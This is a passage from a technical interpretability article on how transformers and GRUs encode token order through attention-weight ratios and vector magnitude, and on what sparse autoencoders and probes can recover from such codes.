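where v_x and v_y are the unit vectors along which the head writes the tokens. Let a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, and let any two token vectors have a cosine of 0.2. A tied readout takes the inner product of h with each token's vector. The reading for x is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.76, and the other readings follow in the same way:

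| Input | Reading for x | Reading for y | Reading for an absent token |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, then y | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| y, then x | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Equal weights, either order | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The gap between the first token's reading and the second's is

(a − b)(1 − cosine)

or 0.32 in this example. It disappears if the weights are equal, because h is then the same for both orders. The gap between the second token and an absent one is b(1 − cosine), or 0.24. If the weights sum to one, raising a widens the first gap and narrows the second. The two gaps are equal when a is 2/3.

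### Where the unequal weights come from

When a single head writes h, a and b are its attention weights. Softmax makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its attention score, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the two scores:

a/b = exp(score of x − score of y)

Attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 require the two tokens' scores to differ by about 0.85, and this difference has to come from the tokens' positions. If the scores also depended on token identity, and this raised y's score by more than 0.85 relative to x's, y would get the larger weight even in second place. The code therefore works for every pair only if token identity affects the score difference less than position does.

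*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that position can affect a head's output. Position can change the attention weights or transform the vectors that the head copies. RoPE and ALiBi, two common position encodings, change only the weights. Some models instead add a position vector to each token's embedding, and the head then copies part of that vector too. But if the weights are the same for every pair, this adds the same constant to h whichever token came first. In all these designs, a single head can record the order of two tokens only through their weights.

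Attention weights cannot be used to distinguish two copies of the same token because, as Guo and colleagues point out, moving attention between identical tokens leaves the output unchanged. This doesn't matter for a pair, since swapping two copies of x gives the same pair. When both tokens are x, the reading for x is 1 instead of 0.76, which reveals the repetition.

A code that relies on weights alone suits short lists much better than long ones. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the lists ABB and BAA both produce 0.5·v_A + 0.5·v_B. The code avoids such collisions only if every set of positions has a different total weight. A list of n positions has 2ⁿ such sets, with totals between 0 and 1, so at least two of the totals differ by no more than 1/(2ⁿ − 1). This limit is 0.33 for two tokens, 0.14 for three and 0.002 for nine.

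### What normalisation removes

In the example, h has a length of about 0.81. A normalisation layer that divides by this length changes the readings from 0.76, 0.44 and 0.20 to 0.93, 0.54 and 0.25. Both coefficients grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 7 to 3.

The ratio survives because it is an angle. Let φ be the angle between v_x and v_y. Then h lies between them, at an angle θ from v_x given by

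tan θ = b·sin φ / (a + b·cos φ)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by a leaves an expression that depends only on b/a and φ. If the cosine between the two token vectors is 0.2, they are about 78 degrees apart. The vector h then lies 21 degrees from v_x when x comes first and 57 degrees when y comes first. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which changes the token vectors but not their coefficients.

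Normalisation preserves a vector's overall size only relative to something else in the stream. Suppose a later layer adds a vector u of length 1, perpendicular to h. If h also has length 1, their sum points halfway between them. If h has length 10, the sum points within 6 degrees of h, and u contributes only a small part of the next layer's input. A longer h therefore weakens the effect of whatever later layers add to it, even though every layer receives a vector of standard size.

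*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes that in models with LayerNorm, a vector's direction mainly determines where attention goes, while its magnitude affects how strongly later steps process the information. Its experiments also suggest that magnitude carries information about a word's depth in the grammatical structure of a sentence. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis that may not apply to models with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting the average. Dilution occurs with both kinds of normalisation, so it alone cannot explain a difference between them.

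A ratio code does not need a separate reference vector, because each token provides the scale for the other.

### Why the second token is harder to read

The first token is easy to find because its linear reading is the largest. With three or more possible tokens, no other set of linear readings can find the second token in the same way for every pair.

Suppose a readout gives each token k a score uₖ·h + βₖ, where uₖ can be any vector and βₖ any bias, and picks the token with the highest score. Suppose also that it correctly identifies the second token for every ordered pair of different tokens. We can relabel the tokens in every possible way and average the resulting readouts. The second token scores highest under each relabelling, so it also scores highest in the averaged readout.

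Averaging removes any difference in how the readout treats particular tokens. What remains is one weight p on a token's own coefficient, another weight q on every other token's coefficient, and a common bias β. The averaged score is therefore

scoreₖ = β + q(a + b) + (p − q)·fₖ

where fₖ is the coefficient of token k: a for x, b for y and 0 for any absent token. The first two terms are the same for every token. If p is larger than q, x wins because it has the largest coefficient. If p is smaller than q, an absent token wins because it has the smallest. If they are equal, all the tokens tie. The second token has the middle coefficient and never wins, which contradicts the assumption. With only two possible tokens there is no absent token, so a readout could simply pick the smaller coefficient.

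A picture with three tokens makes the difficulty easier to see. Draw a triangle with corners A, B and C, and place each ordered pair on the side between its two tokens, closer to the first. Going round the triangle, the pairs are

AB, BA, BC, CB, CA, AC

The first tokens are A, B, B, C, C, A, so pairs with the same first token are neighbours and straight lines can separate the three groups. The second tokens are B, A, C, B, A, C, so pairs with the same second token are on opposite sides. The line from AB to CB therefore crosses the line from BA to CA. A linear readout that gives the same output at both ends of a line gives that output everywhere on the line, so at the crossing it would have to output both B and A. This version of the argument also covers weights that vary from pair to pair, as long as they sum to one and the first is always larger.

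Extra dimensions don't help, because neither argument depends on the directions of the token vectors. Even if the vectors were perpendicular, the readout could not recover the second token. Normalisation doesn't help a readout without biases either, because it multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. With biases, normalisation could change which score is highest if the length of h varied between pairs, and the proof does not cover that case.

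### Two ways to recover it

Given the first token, the model can recover the second by subtraction. Subtracting 0.7·v_x from h leaves 0.3·v_y, and the readings for x, y and an absent token become 0.06, 0.30 and 0.06. A model that produces its answer one token at a time receives x as its next input, so it can subtract in a linear step. Subtraction also handles repeated tokens. If the pair is x and x, the remainder is 0.3·v_x and the second answer is again x, whereas a rule that excluded the first answer would fail. The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied use the same method to recover longer sequences.

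Otherwise the model needs a nonlinear step that responds to middling values. Two ReLU neurons per token are enough in the example. For a reading r, they can compute

ReLU(r − 0.3) − 3·ReLU(r − 0.6)

This gives −0.02 for x, 0.14 for y and 0 for an absent token, so y now has the highest score. The thresholds work because all the cosines are equal. If the cosines could vary between −μ and μ, y's reading could fall to 0.3 − 0.7μ and an absent token's could rise to μ, so fixed thresholds would work for every pair only if μ were below about 0.18. Among 100 random directions in 64 dimensions, a few pairs would typically have an absolute cosine above 0.4, so fixed thresholds would make some mistakes unless training arranged the directions better than chance.

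An attention-only transformer has no ReLU neurons, but it could use the first answer above, or the softmax in a later attention layer, which is also nonlinear. It could also avoid the problem by using a second head to copy the second token.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a related case in a model that does have MLP layers. In one type of solution, a single attention layer attends mostly to the next token in sorted order and partly to larger ones, and writes a weighted mixture of them. Even when the largest weight falls on the wrong token, the model still predicts a correct one. The researchers hypothesize that attention selects a set of candidates, and the MLP layers and the unembedding choose among them.

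### From a ratio to separate directions

Wattenberg and Viégas write the general form of matrix binding as

r = Ax + By

with a different matrix for each role. A single head multiplies both tokens by the same matrix OV and differs only in how much weight it gives them, so its role matrices are a·OV and b·OV. They are different, and the two orders therefore produce different vectors. In this narrow sense, the ratio code is a special case of matrix binding.

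However, the usual method of reading the slots fails when the matrices are proportional. The inner products of r with Avᵢ and Bvᵢ then differ only by a constant factor, so they can't be used to tell the two slots apart.

A second head can change this. Suppose two heads write to separate subspaces, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If their value and output matrices otherwise copy each token unchanged, the two subspaces contain

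first = 0.7x + 0.3y

second = 0.3x + 0.7y

Neither head separates the tokens, but together they make both linearly readable:

x = (0.7·first − 0.3·second)/0.4

y = (0.7·second − 0.3·first)/0.4

Each token now has a different direction in each role. The two directions for one token are about 44 degrees apart, so they still overlap considerably. If the two subspaces contain independent noise of equal size, the readout amplifies that noise by a factor of about 1.9. Heads whose weights differed more would amplify it less. If both heads used the same weights, the role matrices would still be proportional, so the second head would not help.

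The two heads of the fact-lookup model in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* have more distinct roles. One writes the address and the other writes the answer, so the model can store a fact's two entities separately without comparing the sizes of their vectors.

Rotating the copied vectors by an amount that depends on their position also separates the roles. Even a single head can then write x and y through matrices that are not proportional. Guo and colleagues used such rotations in models that copy strings with many repeated tokens. These models copied perfectly at every length tested within the training range, and almost perfectly up to about 5,005 tokens, where the combination of rotations starts to repeat. The standard position methods they tested lost accuracy on repeated strings even near the longest training length.

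A direct test would be to train the *Order by Scale* model on the same task with one head and then with two. If the ratio code appears only when a single head has to carry both tokens, the architecture is the likely cause. If it also appears when the model can use two heads, training must produce it for some other reason.

### How much space the ratio saves

With T possible tokens, a ratio code needs T directions, whereas separate directions for two roles take up to 2T. For 100 tokens in a stream of 64 dimensions, the Welch bound on the largest overlap is

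100 directions: √(36/(64 × 99)) ≈ 0.075

200 directions: √(136/(64 × 199)) ≈ 0.103

The ratio code therefore allows smaller overlaps, but it writes the second token with a smaller coefficient. Suppose both sets of directions attain their bounds. With separate directions, a model can write both tokens at full length, and the first then changes the reading of the second by up to 0.103, or about 10 per cent of its value. In the ratio code, the first token changes that reading by up to 0.7 × 0.075, or 0.053, which is about 18 per cent of the second token's coefficient of 0.3. The second token changes the reading of the first by at most about 3 per cent. The ratio code thus makes the first token easier to read and the second harder, even without counting the difficulty of telling the two apart.

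The saving is even smaller if the directions are not specially arranged. A typical overlap between random directions in 64 dimensions is about 0.125, whether there are 100 directions or 200, and only the most extreme overlaps get worse with the larger number. The earlier estimate based on Vompa's guarantee also gave a saving of only about 11 dimensions. That estimate was for full-size coefficients, and a coefficient of 0.3 leaves much less room for error.

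The ratio code saves the most when the number of dimensions lies between T and 2T. In 64 dimensions, 50 tokens can have perpendicular directions, but 100 token-role combinations cannot. Outside this range, a shortage of dimensions is only a weak reason to prefer the ratio code. A shortage of attention heads may be a stronger reason, because a single head can write an unequal mixture of the two token vectors without learning a second matrix.

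### Is a ratio still a linear code?

*Order by Scale* concludes that its result challenges the prevailing view that transformer features are binary and independent. Whether features are binary and whether they are independent need to be considered separately.

The formal versions of the linear representation hypothesis allow features to take graded values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines a feature's strength as a real number that depends on the input. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the coefficient as a weight, "or sometimes just presence or absence". The toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues stored values between 0 and 1. If each token's coefficient is the feature, then h = 0.7·v_x + 0.3·v_y is a standard linear representation. Superposition applies unchanged, because only two of the T coefficients are nonzero, their directions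 can overlap, and a linear readout recovers both with some interference.

The result counts against the common shortcut of describing a feature only by whether it is active. Both tokens are active in both orders, so a list of active features would be the same for "x, then y" and "y, then x".

The case against linearity is stronger if the features are "x is first" and "x is second", because the code then breaks the scaling criterion from Olah's essay for Anthropic. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Lee and colleagues discuss, fits that criterion because increasing its activation steers the model towards text about the bridge. In the ratio code, increasing x's coefficient from 0.3 to 0.7 while y's falls from 0.7 to 0.3 moves x from second place to first, even though the vector for x keeps its direction. Csordás and colleagues also describe a linear code as one in which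 each position has its own subspace that a readout can access independently. The ratio code doesn't fit this description because both positions use the same directions.

If 100 tokens have perpendicular directions and all ordered pairs of different tokens are equally common, the best linear estimate of whether a given token is first has an R² of 0.84. The best linear estimate of whether it is second has an R² of 0.15. As the number of tokens grows, these values approach a²/(a² + b²) and b²/(a² + b²), so a larger first weight raises the first R² and lowers the second. A single threshold can still detect perfectly whether a token is first, because only the first token has a coefficient of 0.7. Detecting whether a token is second takes two thresholds, one to exclude absent tokens and the other to exclude the first token.

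*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates two claims, and only the one about linear readout fails here. If the roles are binary features, "x is first" adds 0.7·v_x and "x is second" adds 0.3·v_x, so both enter the vector linearly. Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition allows nonlinear readouts, so the 200 role features can count as superposition under it. A token's coefficient is 0 if it has neither role, 0.3 if it is only second, 0.7 if it is only first and 1 if it is both. These four values are different, so a nonlinear readout can recover the two features even though they share the same direction.

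The ratio code also has no single direction for order. Suppose a model has to decide whether two different tokens are in alphabetical order. With separate role directions, one linear readout can do this by subtracting the first token's alphabetical rank from the second's and checking whether the result is positive. With the ratio code, a linear readout gives the tokens scores s_A, s_B and s_C and compares the weighted sum of the two scores in a pair with a threshold. Accepting AB and rejecting BA requires s_A > s_B, and accepting BC and rejecting CB requires s_B > s_C. But accepting BC and rejecting BA requires s_C > s_A, which contradicts the first two conditions. A linear readout can tell the two orders of a known pair apart by projecting h onto v_x − v_y, but each pair requires a different direction.

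Independence is the more serious part of the challenge. If the weights were always 0.7 and 0.3, each coefficient would identify its token's role without any comparison. But if the head gives 60 per cent of its attention to other tokens and divides the rest in the same ratio, the coefficients become 0.28 and 0.12. The first token's coefficient is then close to the second's earlier value of 0.3, so only comparing the two coefficients shows which token came first.

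An intervention could test whether a trained model compares the two coefficients. If x has a coefficient of 0.7 and y has 0.3, researchers could raise y's to 0.9 and leave x's unchanged. A model that compares them should now output y as the first token, while a model that identifies the first token by a coefficient near 0.7 should still output x. If the order reversed, the meaning of x's coefficient would depend on y's, and describing x's feature alone could not fully explain the model's answer.

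## Storing position in overall size

A ratio code compares two coefficients. A network could instead store position in a vector's overall length, so that the same token written at a different length stands for a different position. The clearest trained example comes from the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, which write each token of a list at a different order of magnitude. A recurrent network has no residual stream. It updates a single state vector with a fixed number of dimensions at every token, so that vector has to hold everything the network will need later.

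### Repeating a list from memory

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which use learned gates to control how much of each coordinate a new token overwrites. Each network read a list of one to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols with repeats allowed. After a start signal, it had to output the same list, receiving each of its outputs as the next input. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six state sizes. The smallest networks, with 48 dimensions, repeated 95 per cent of lists exactly, and those with 128 or more made almost no mistakes.

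The researchers first guessed that each position had its own linear subspace. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. Interchange interventions, which copied the coordinates for some positions from one list's state into another's, worked only in large networks. The researchers next guessed that the subspaces held pairs of neighbouring tokens. Storing pairs would help a network that can look up its last output and find the token that followed it. This second guess explained the medium-sized networks but not the smallest.

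The gates suggested a third answer. A GRU updates its state by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜuₜ

where uₜ comes mainly from the new token and zₜ holds one gate value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, different coordinates shut sharply at different positions, which freezes a separate part of the state for each token. In one with 64, all the gates closed gradually and together.

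Suppose every coordinate has the same gate, with values of 1, 0.29, 0.10 and 0.04 for four tokens. Each update also shrinks what is already in the state, so the tokens end up with coefficients of about 0.62, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04, each about 0.4 times the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the tokens lie in layers of different sizes.

To test this, they tried to replace a single token in the state without changing the others:

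h′ = h + sⱼ(e_new − e_old)

Here e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the two tokens, and the scale sⱼ depends only on the position j, mainly through an exponential term γʲ. An intervention succeeded if the network then output the list with only that token changed.

| What the intervention changes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for one position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
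| Subspaces for neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Token at the position's scale | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

With both the exponential and the linear term of the scale held fixed, the last method reached only 21 per cent.

The evidence that the small networks use a magnitude code is that the other two methods fail on them and that their states are hard to decode all at once. At size 64, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of lists and a small nonlinear network 4 per cent, while a probe that read the largest token, subtracted it and then read the next recovered 97 per cent. The bottom row alone would not be enough evidence, because its method also works on large networks that have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the method can imitate the large networks' gates by letting different coordinates decay at different rates.

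The test also does not isolate size, because each coordinate can be scaled separately. If one coordinate is multiplied by 0.4 at each position and another by 0.8, a token that adds (0.4, 0.8) at position 1 adds (0.064, 0.512) at position 3, so its direction changes by about 19 degrees.

### Width and feedback

Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than the number of perpendicular directions available in 64 dimensions. The 30 symbols alone need only 30 such directions, which fit even in 48 dimensions. A scale code therefore lets a narrow network avoid overlapping directions. The table shows that networks switched to separate subspaces as width increased.

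A narrow network does not have to store position in overall size. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own outputs as input and so could not subtract them. At size 64, these networks repeated the lists perfectly. A linear probe recovered 89 per cent of the lists from their states, and subspace interventions on neighbouring pairs worked 95 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the scale method. Subspace interventions can therefore work in a state this small, so their failure on the other networks was not a fault of the method.

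A state of 64 dimensions can evidently hold the lists in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Networks trained with feedback learned the layered code instead. With 48 dimensions, the networks without feedback struggled with the task, so the layered code also seems to save space.

These results concern recurrent networks. Csordás and colleagues expect that transformers could learn similar codes but did not test this. Lee and colleagues list exceptions to the strong linear hypothesis, and the only code based on size in that list comes from a GRU. A transformer has less need for such a code because earlier tokens stay available at their own positions.

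### When the layers run together

Csordás and colleagues also built a simple version by hand, in which each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous one. All five copies they trained repeated every test list correctly. Suppose the symbols have perpendicular unit directions and the list is A B B C. The scales are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, so the state is

h = A + 0.56B + 0.064C

The two copies of B have merged into one coefficient, but the decoder can separate them because it knows which scale to subtract at each step:

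| Step | A | B | C | Output | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.064 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.064 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.064 | B | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | C | 0.064 |

This works for every list only if later copies of one symbol can never add up to more than the current token. With a ratio of γ between neighbouring scales, their total stays below

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

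times the current scale, and this is less than 1 if γ is below one half. With a ratio of 0.6, the list B A A A gives B a coefficient of 1 and A a coefficient of 1.18, so the decoder outputs A first. At about 0.618, where γ + γ² = 1, the lists A B B and B A A produce exactly the same vector, and no decoder could tell them apart.

A small ratio gives the last tokens very small scales. At 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of 0.00066. If its direction overlapped with the first token's by only 0.001, the first token would contribute more to the ninth's reading than the ninth itself. Subtracting each token after reading it largely avoids this problem, because the interference shrinks along with the signal. With a ratio of 0.4 and exact subtraction, every step gives the right token as long as all overlaps between directions are below 0.2.

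The subtraction must be very precise, however, because an error of 0.1 per cent in removing the first token leaves a remainder of 0.001, which is again larger than the ninth token. Csordás and colleagues found that networks learned the layered code easily even with 16-bit numbers that have only about eight significant binary digits. They suggest that many coordinates may store the same information, but they do not know how much such a code can hold.

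### Size combined with rotation

A follow-up experiment suggests that size is only part of the code in a network trained on natural words. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) examines a 128-unit LSTM, another gated recurrent network, that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. As in the GRUs, each sound changed the state less at later positions. The direction of the change also rotated with position, so that the same sound at distant positions produced nearly perpendicular changes.

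Momeni and colleagues then replaced single sounds in the network's state. When the edit turned a real word into an invented one, the scale method of Csordás and colleagues succeeded 63 per cent of the time. A method that combined a falling scale with a steady rotation reached 72 per cent, and its advantage came mostly from the fourth position onwards, where the scales are small and close together. Subspaces for single positions never worked. Adding the rotation to the original scale formula lowered accuracy slightly, from 65 to 62 per cent.

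This evidence comes from a single trained network, but it fits the arithmetic of falling scales, which makes late positions hard to separate by size alone. Rotation gives each sound a different direction in each position, as matrix binding does, so the two kinds of code can overlap. Momeni and colleagues also found that responses in human auditory cortex changed less from one sound to the next later in a word, but this correlation does not show that the brain uses the size of the change to determine position.

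### How attention produces size signals

The GRU's coefficients of 0.62, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04 sum to one, up to rounding, so an attention head could produce the same mixture if its attention scores fell by 0.92 from each token to the next. ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, produces weights that shrink in this way, with the largest weight on the nearest token. In the eight-head version used by Guo and colleagues, the steepest head lowers the score by 0.5 per position. If content does not affect the scores, each weight is then 0.61 times that of the next nearer token, and this ratio is too high to decode long lists with repeated tokens by subtraction.

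A head can also record position without favouring near or far tokens. Suppose it attends equally to all n tokens so far, and only the first has a component along some marker direction. The head then writes the marker with a coefficient of 1/n, and moving one position further changes it by

1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1))

The coefficient changes by 0.009 at position 10, but only 0.000001 at position 1,000. The small counting models with a start marker also compute a number from the marker's share of attention.

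The marker has to differ from the other tokens. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a transformer without position encodings gives the same output at every position if all its input tokens are identical.

In long texts, neighbouring positions differ more if the marker receives more weight than other tokens. If it receives *a* times the weight of any other token, its share is *a*/(*a* + *n* − 1), and neighbouring positions differ most when *a* is about *n*. The difference is then roughly 1/(4*n*), or 0.00025 at position 1,000. This is 250 times the difference with equal weights, and requires only that the marker's attention score be 6.9 higher than the other tokens' scores. The best value of *a* depends on the position, but several heads could cover different ranges.

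Even without a marker, averaging makes a vector's length depend on its position. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) studies a transformer with random weights and no position encoding, using random vectors as input tokens. Its attention weights are nearly equal, so the attention output at position n is roughly the average of n unrelated vectors, which has a mean squared length proportional to 1/n. A small classifier trained on the transformer's outputs could estimate each token's position in a sequence of 512. Late positions should be hardest to estimate, because the lengths barely differ there.

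A trained model does not necessarily use this signal. Chi and colleagues found that the lengths in a pretrained model still followed the pattern in the lowest layer but departed from it in higher layers. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) tested whether length puts pairs of positions in the right order, using six-layer transformers trained on tasks such as addition and reversing digits. Averaged over four tasks, ordering by length was correct for about 95 per cent of pairs after the first layer but only 60 per cent after the last, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

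Zuo and colleagues found a more durable signal in the similarity between vectors. Vectors that are close together in the text tend to point in similar directions, and after the last layer this similarity still ordered 82 per cent of pairs correctly. Averaging again explains this, because neighbouring averages contain almost the same terms.

The similarity signal also weakens with length if heads average over the whole text. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that at position 1,000, two averages ten positions apart share 99 per cent of their terms, which by their formula gives a cosine of 0.995. If each head averages only the last 64 tokens, the cosine is 0.84 however long the text is. Dawes and colleagues trained models that alternate such local layers with global layers that have no position encoding, and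 found that the global layers learned to use this similarity to favour nearby tokens. Rescaling the vectors does not remove the signal, because it lies in their direction.

### What has to survive normalisation

As with the ratio between two tokens, a signal in size survives normalisation only relative to something else in the stream. The current token's embedding can serve as this reference. In the random transformer of Chi and colleagues, the embedding has a variance of 0.0004 per coordinate, while the attention output has about 0.094/m at position m. The embedding's share of the total variance is therefore

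m/(m + 236)

This share is 0.4 per cent at position 1, 50 per cent at position 236 and 68 per cent at position 512. Normalisation makes the total the same at every position but keeps the shares, so a later layer can still estimate the position.

The other tokens in the average can also act as a reference, but an unreliable one. Suppose a marker and 99 other tokens all have unit vectors perpendicular to each other. Their average has a length of 0.1, so normalising it raises the marker's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. If the 99 other tokens are instead identical, the average has a length of about 0.99, and the marker's coefficient stays near 0.01. The position is 100 in both cases, but the normalised coefficients differ by a factor of about ten. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to the average before normalisation brings the two coefficients much closer, to about 0.010 and 0.007.

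In a transformer, a layered code could fail to distinguish lists of repeated tokens. With a ratio of 0.4, the lists A, AA and AAA have coefficients of 1, 1.4 and 1.56 along a single direction. A GRU can tell them apart by size, but normalisation makes all three identical unless the residual stream also contains a component that does not grow with A's coefficient.

### What rounding removes

Computers add attention weights with limited precision, so each sum may be rounded. With eight significant binary digits, a running sum of ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. The sum then no longer records how many tokens the head has read.

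Guo and colleagues used this to prove a theorem about copying. It covers transformers whose only position information is an adjustment to the attention scores that stops changing beyond some distance, including models with no position encoding. If the numbers have p bits and the hardware adds and rounds from left to right, a sum of equal terms stops changing after at most 2ᵖ additions. This happens in each layer in turn. After a long enough run of one token, another copy does not change the model's prediction, so a model that correctly continues the run can never end it. Extra width does not help, because the sums in every head have stopped changing. With exact sums, the share of attention on the tokens before the run would still indicate its length.

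Guo and colleagues also trained transformers to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, models without position encodings copied 75 per cent of random strings but only 5 per cent of strings made of one repeated letter. Models that rotate what each head copies reproduced every string exactly at 2,000 letters. When the researchers rotated the queries and keys instead, so that position affected only the attention weights, exact copying fell to zero. On strings of one repeated letter, these models predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end of the string.

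The theorem does not fully explain these failures. For 16-bit numbers, it allows up to 65,536 repeats in each layer before the sums must stop changing, although they can stop much sooner. Software also often keeps running sums in 32 bits, which lets a sum of ones grow to about 16.8 million. Models with RoPE, which the theorem does not cover, copied only 26 per cent of the single-letter strings. A simpler explanation is that it is hard to train a model to use differences as small as 1/n².

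Even when the sum is exact, rounding can also hide position when the model stores the result. With eight significant binary digits, about eight neighbouring positions near 1,000 share the same stored value of 1/n. Giving the marker more attention does not solve this, because it increases the stored value, and with it the rounding error, by more than it increases the difference between positions. More dimensions can help here. If coordinates store different multiples of 1/n, their rounded values change at different positions, so together they can separate positions that no single coordinate can.

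## What sparse autoencoders and probes see when magnitude carries meaning

A sparse autoencoder gives each of its learned directions, or latents, an activation value of zero or more. If a model uses a ratio code and each latent stands for one token, the order of the tokens appears only in these values.

### How training treats activation values

A common training loss adds a penalty on the activation values to the squared reconstruction error:

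loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, zᵢ is the activation value of latent i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The learned directions have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by pairing small values with long directions.

The penalty shrinks every active value by the same amount. If the directions are perpendicular, a token with coefficient c ideally gets the value c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.6 and 0.2. The larger value still marks the first token, but the ratio between the values rises from 2.3 to 3. If λ is 0.6 or more, the second token's latent never activates. TopK autoencoders avoid the shrinkage by keeping the k largest values and setting the rest to zero.

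The penalty can also favour latents for whole combinations of tokens. Two token latents incur a penalty of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, while a single latent pointing along 0.7·v_x + 0.3·v_y incurs only 0.76, which is the length of that vector. With 100 tokens, this solution needs 9,900 latents, one per ordered pair, and a list of active latents would then show the order.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports this preference in a toy model where every input contained one feature from each of two sets. The autoencoders mostly learned combinations, even when the two features' values varied independently. The two features within a set point in opposite directions, and the two sets are perpendicular. For an input with 0.7 of x and 0.3 of y, an autoencoder can therefore use a latent along x + y with value 0.71 and another along x − y with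 value 0.28. These values total 0.99, slightly less than the total of 1 for separate x and y latents. The second value is proportional to the difference between the two features' values, but someone who saw only that this latent was active would wrongly infer that the input contains the opposite of y.

### What an on/off reading discards

Researchers often reduce latents to on or off because binary latents are easier to compare and score. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) treats every activation above zero as "True" to find where latents from two models activate together across 10 million tokens. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), which examines vision models, sets the cut-off from mean activations instead.

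Automated descriptions have the same limit. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to pick out texts on which the latent was active. A latent for token x could get a perfect score on this test with the description "x is in the pair", even though that description leaves out x's position.

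The choice of cut-off determines which distinction survives:

| Role of the token | Coefficient | On if above 0 | On if above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | off | off |
| Second | 0.3 | on | off |
| First | 0.7 | on | on |

A cut-off at 0 keeps "present" and discards "first or second", while one at 0.5 finds only the first token.

Variance explained, the usual measure of reconstruction, stays high despite this loss. Suppose 100 tokens have perpendicular directions and a researcher replaces every active coefficient with the average, 0.5. The result still explains 86 per cent of the variance in h, but it is the same vector for both orders, so no probe trained on it, linear or not, could recover the order.

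Reading units as only on or off hurts performance more on some tasks than on others. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026), keeping only which units were active lowered classification accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points at every width tested, but it always worsened results on regression tasks, where the target is a number. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes using each latent's largest value over a text did worse when those values were binarised, contrary to an earlier report that binarisation helped.

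### A graded latent for order

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* tests these ideas on the ordered-copying model from *Order by Scale*. In one autoencoder trained on that model, the activation value of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98 per cent of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Rescaling the graded latent made the model swap 49.8 per cent of all its outputs, and 77.8 per cent of those where the latent was active.

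The autoencoder had therefore recovered information about order, and according to the study, treating latents only as indicators of presence may misrepresent the model's features. The rescaling is better evidence for this than the correlation. Rescaling zero has no effect, so every swap came from an input where the latent was active, and the two percentages imply that it was active on about 64 per cent of inputs. If the attention difference were normally distributed, a latent with one fixed value on the top 64 per cent of inputs and zero on the rest would already have a correlation of 0.78 with it. The correlation among active inputs alone would be more informative.

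The near-zero correlations also don't show that the other latents carry no information about order. An ideal latent for token x, with values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, would have almost no correlation with the attention difference, which does not depend on whether x is in the pair. Comparing the latents for x and y would still give the order every time.

One graded latent does not explain the whole mechanism. A correlation of 0.807 accounts for 65 per cent of the variance in the attention difference. The latent was inactive on about a third of inputs, so something else must carry the order there. On the inputs where it was active, rescaling it failed to swap 22 per cent of the outputs.

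The overall figure may be close to a half for a simple reason. Rescaling a latent by a fixed factor adds some multiple of its direction to h. Swapping "x, then y" requires raising y's reading relative to x's, and swapping "y, then x" requires the opposite. A multiple that always has the same sign cannot do both. If the model finds the first token by comparing linear readings, rescaling can therefore swap at most half of all ordered pairs, and 49.8 per cent is just under that limit. This could be a coincidence, but the explanation is easy to test. If it is right, the swapped outputs should include only one order of any two tokens, and pushing along the same direction with the opposite sign should swap many of the others.

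### Forcing latents to be on or off

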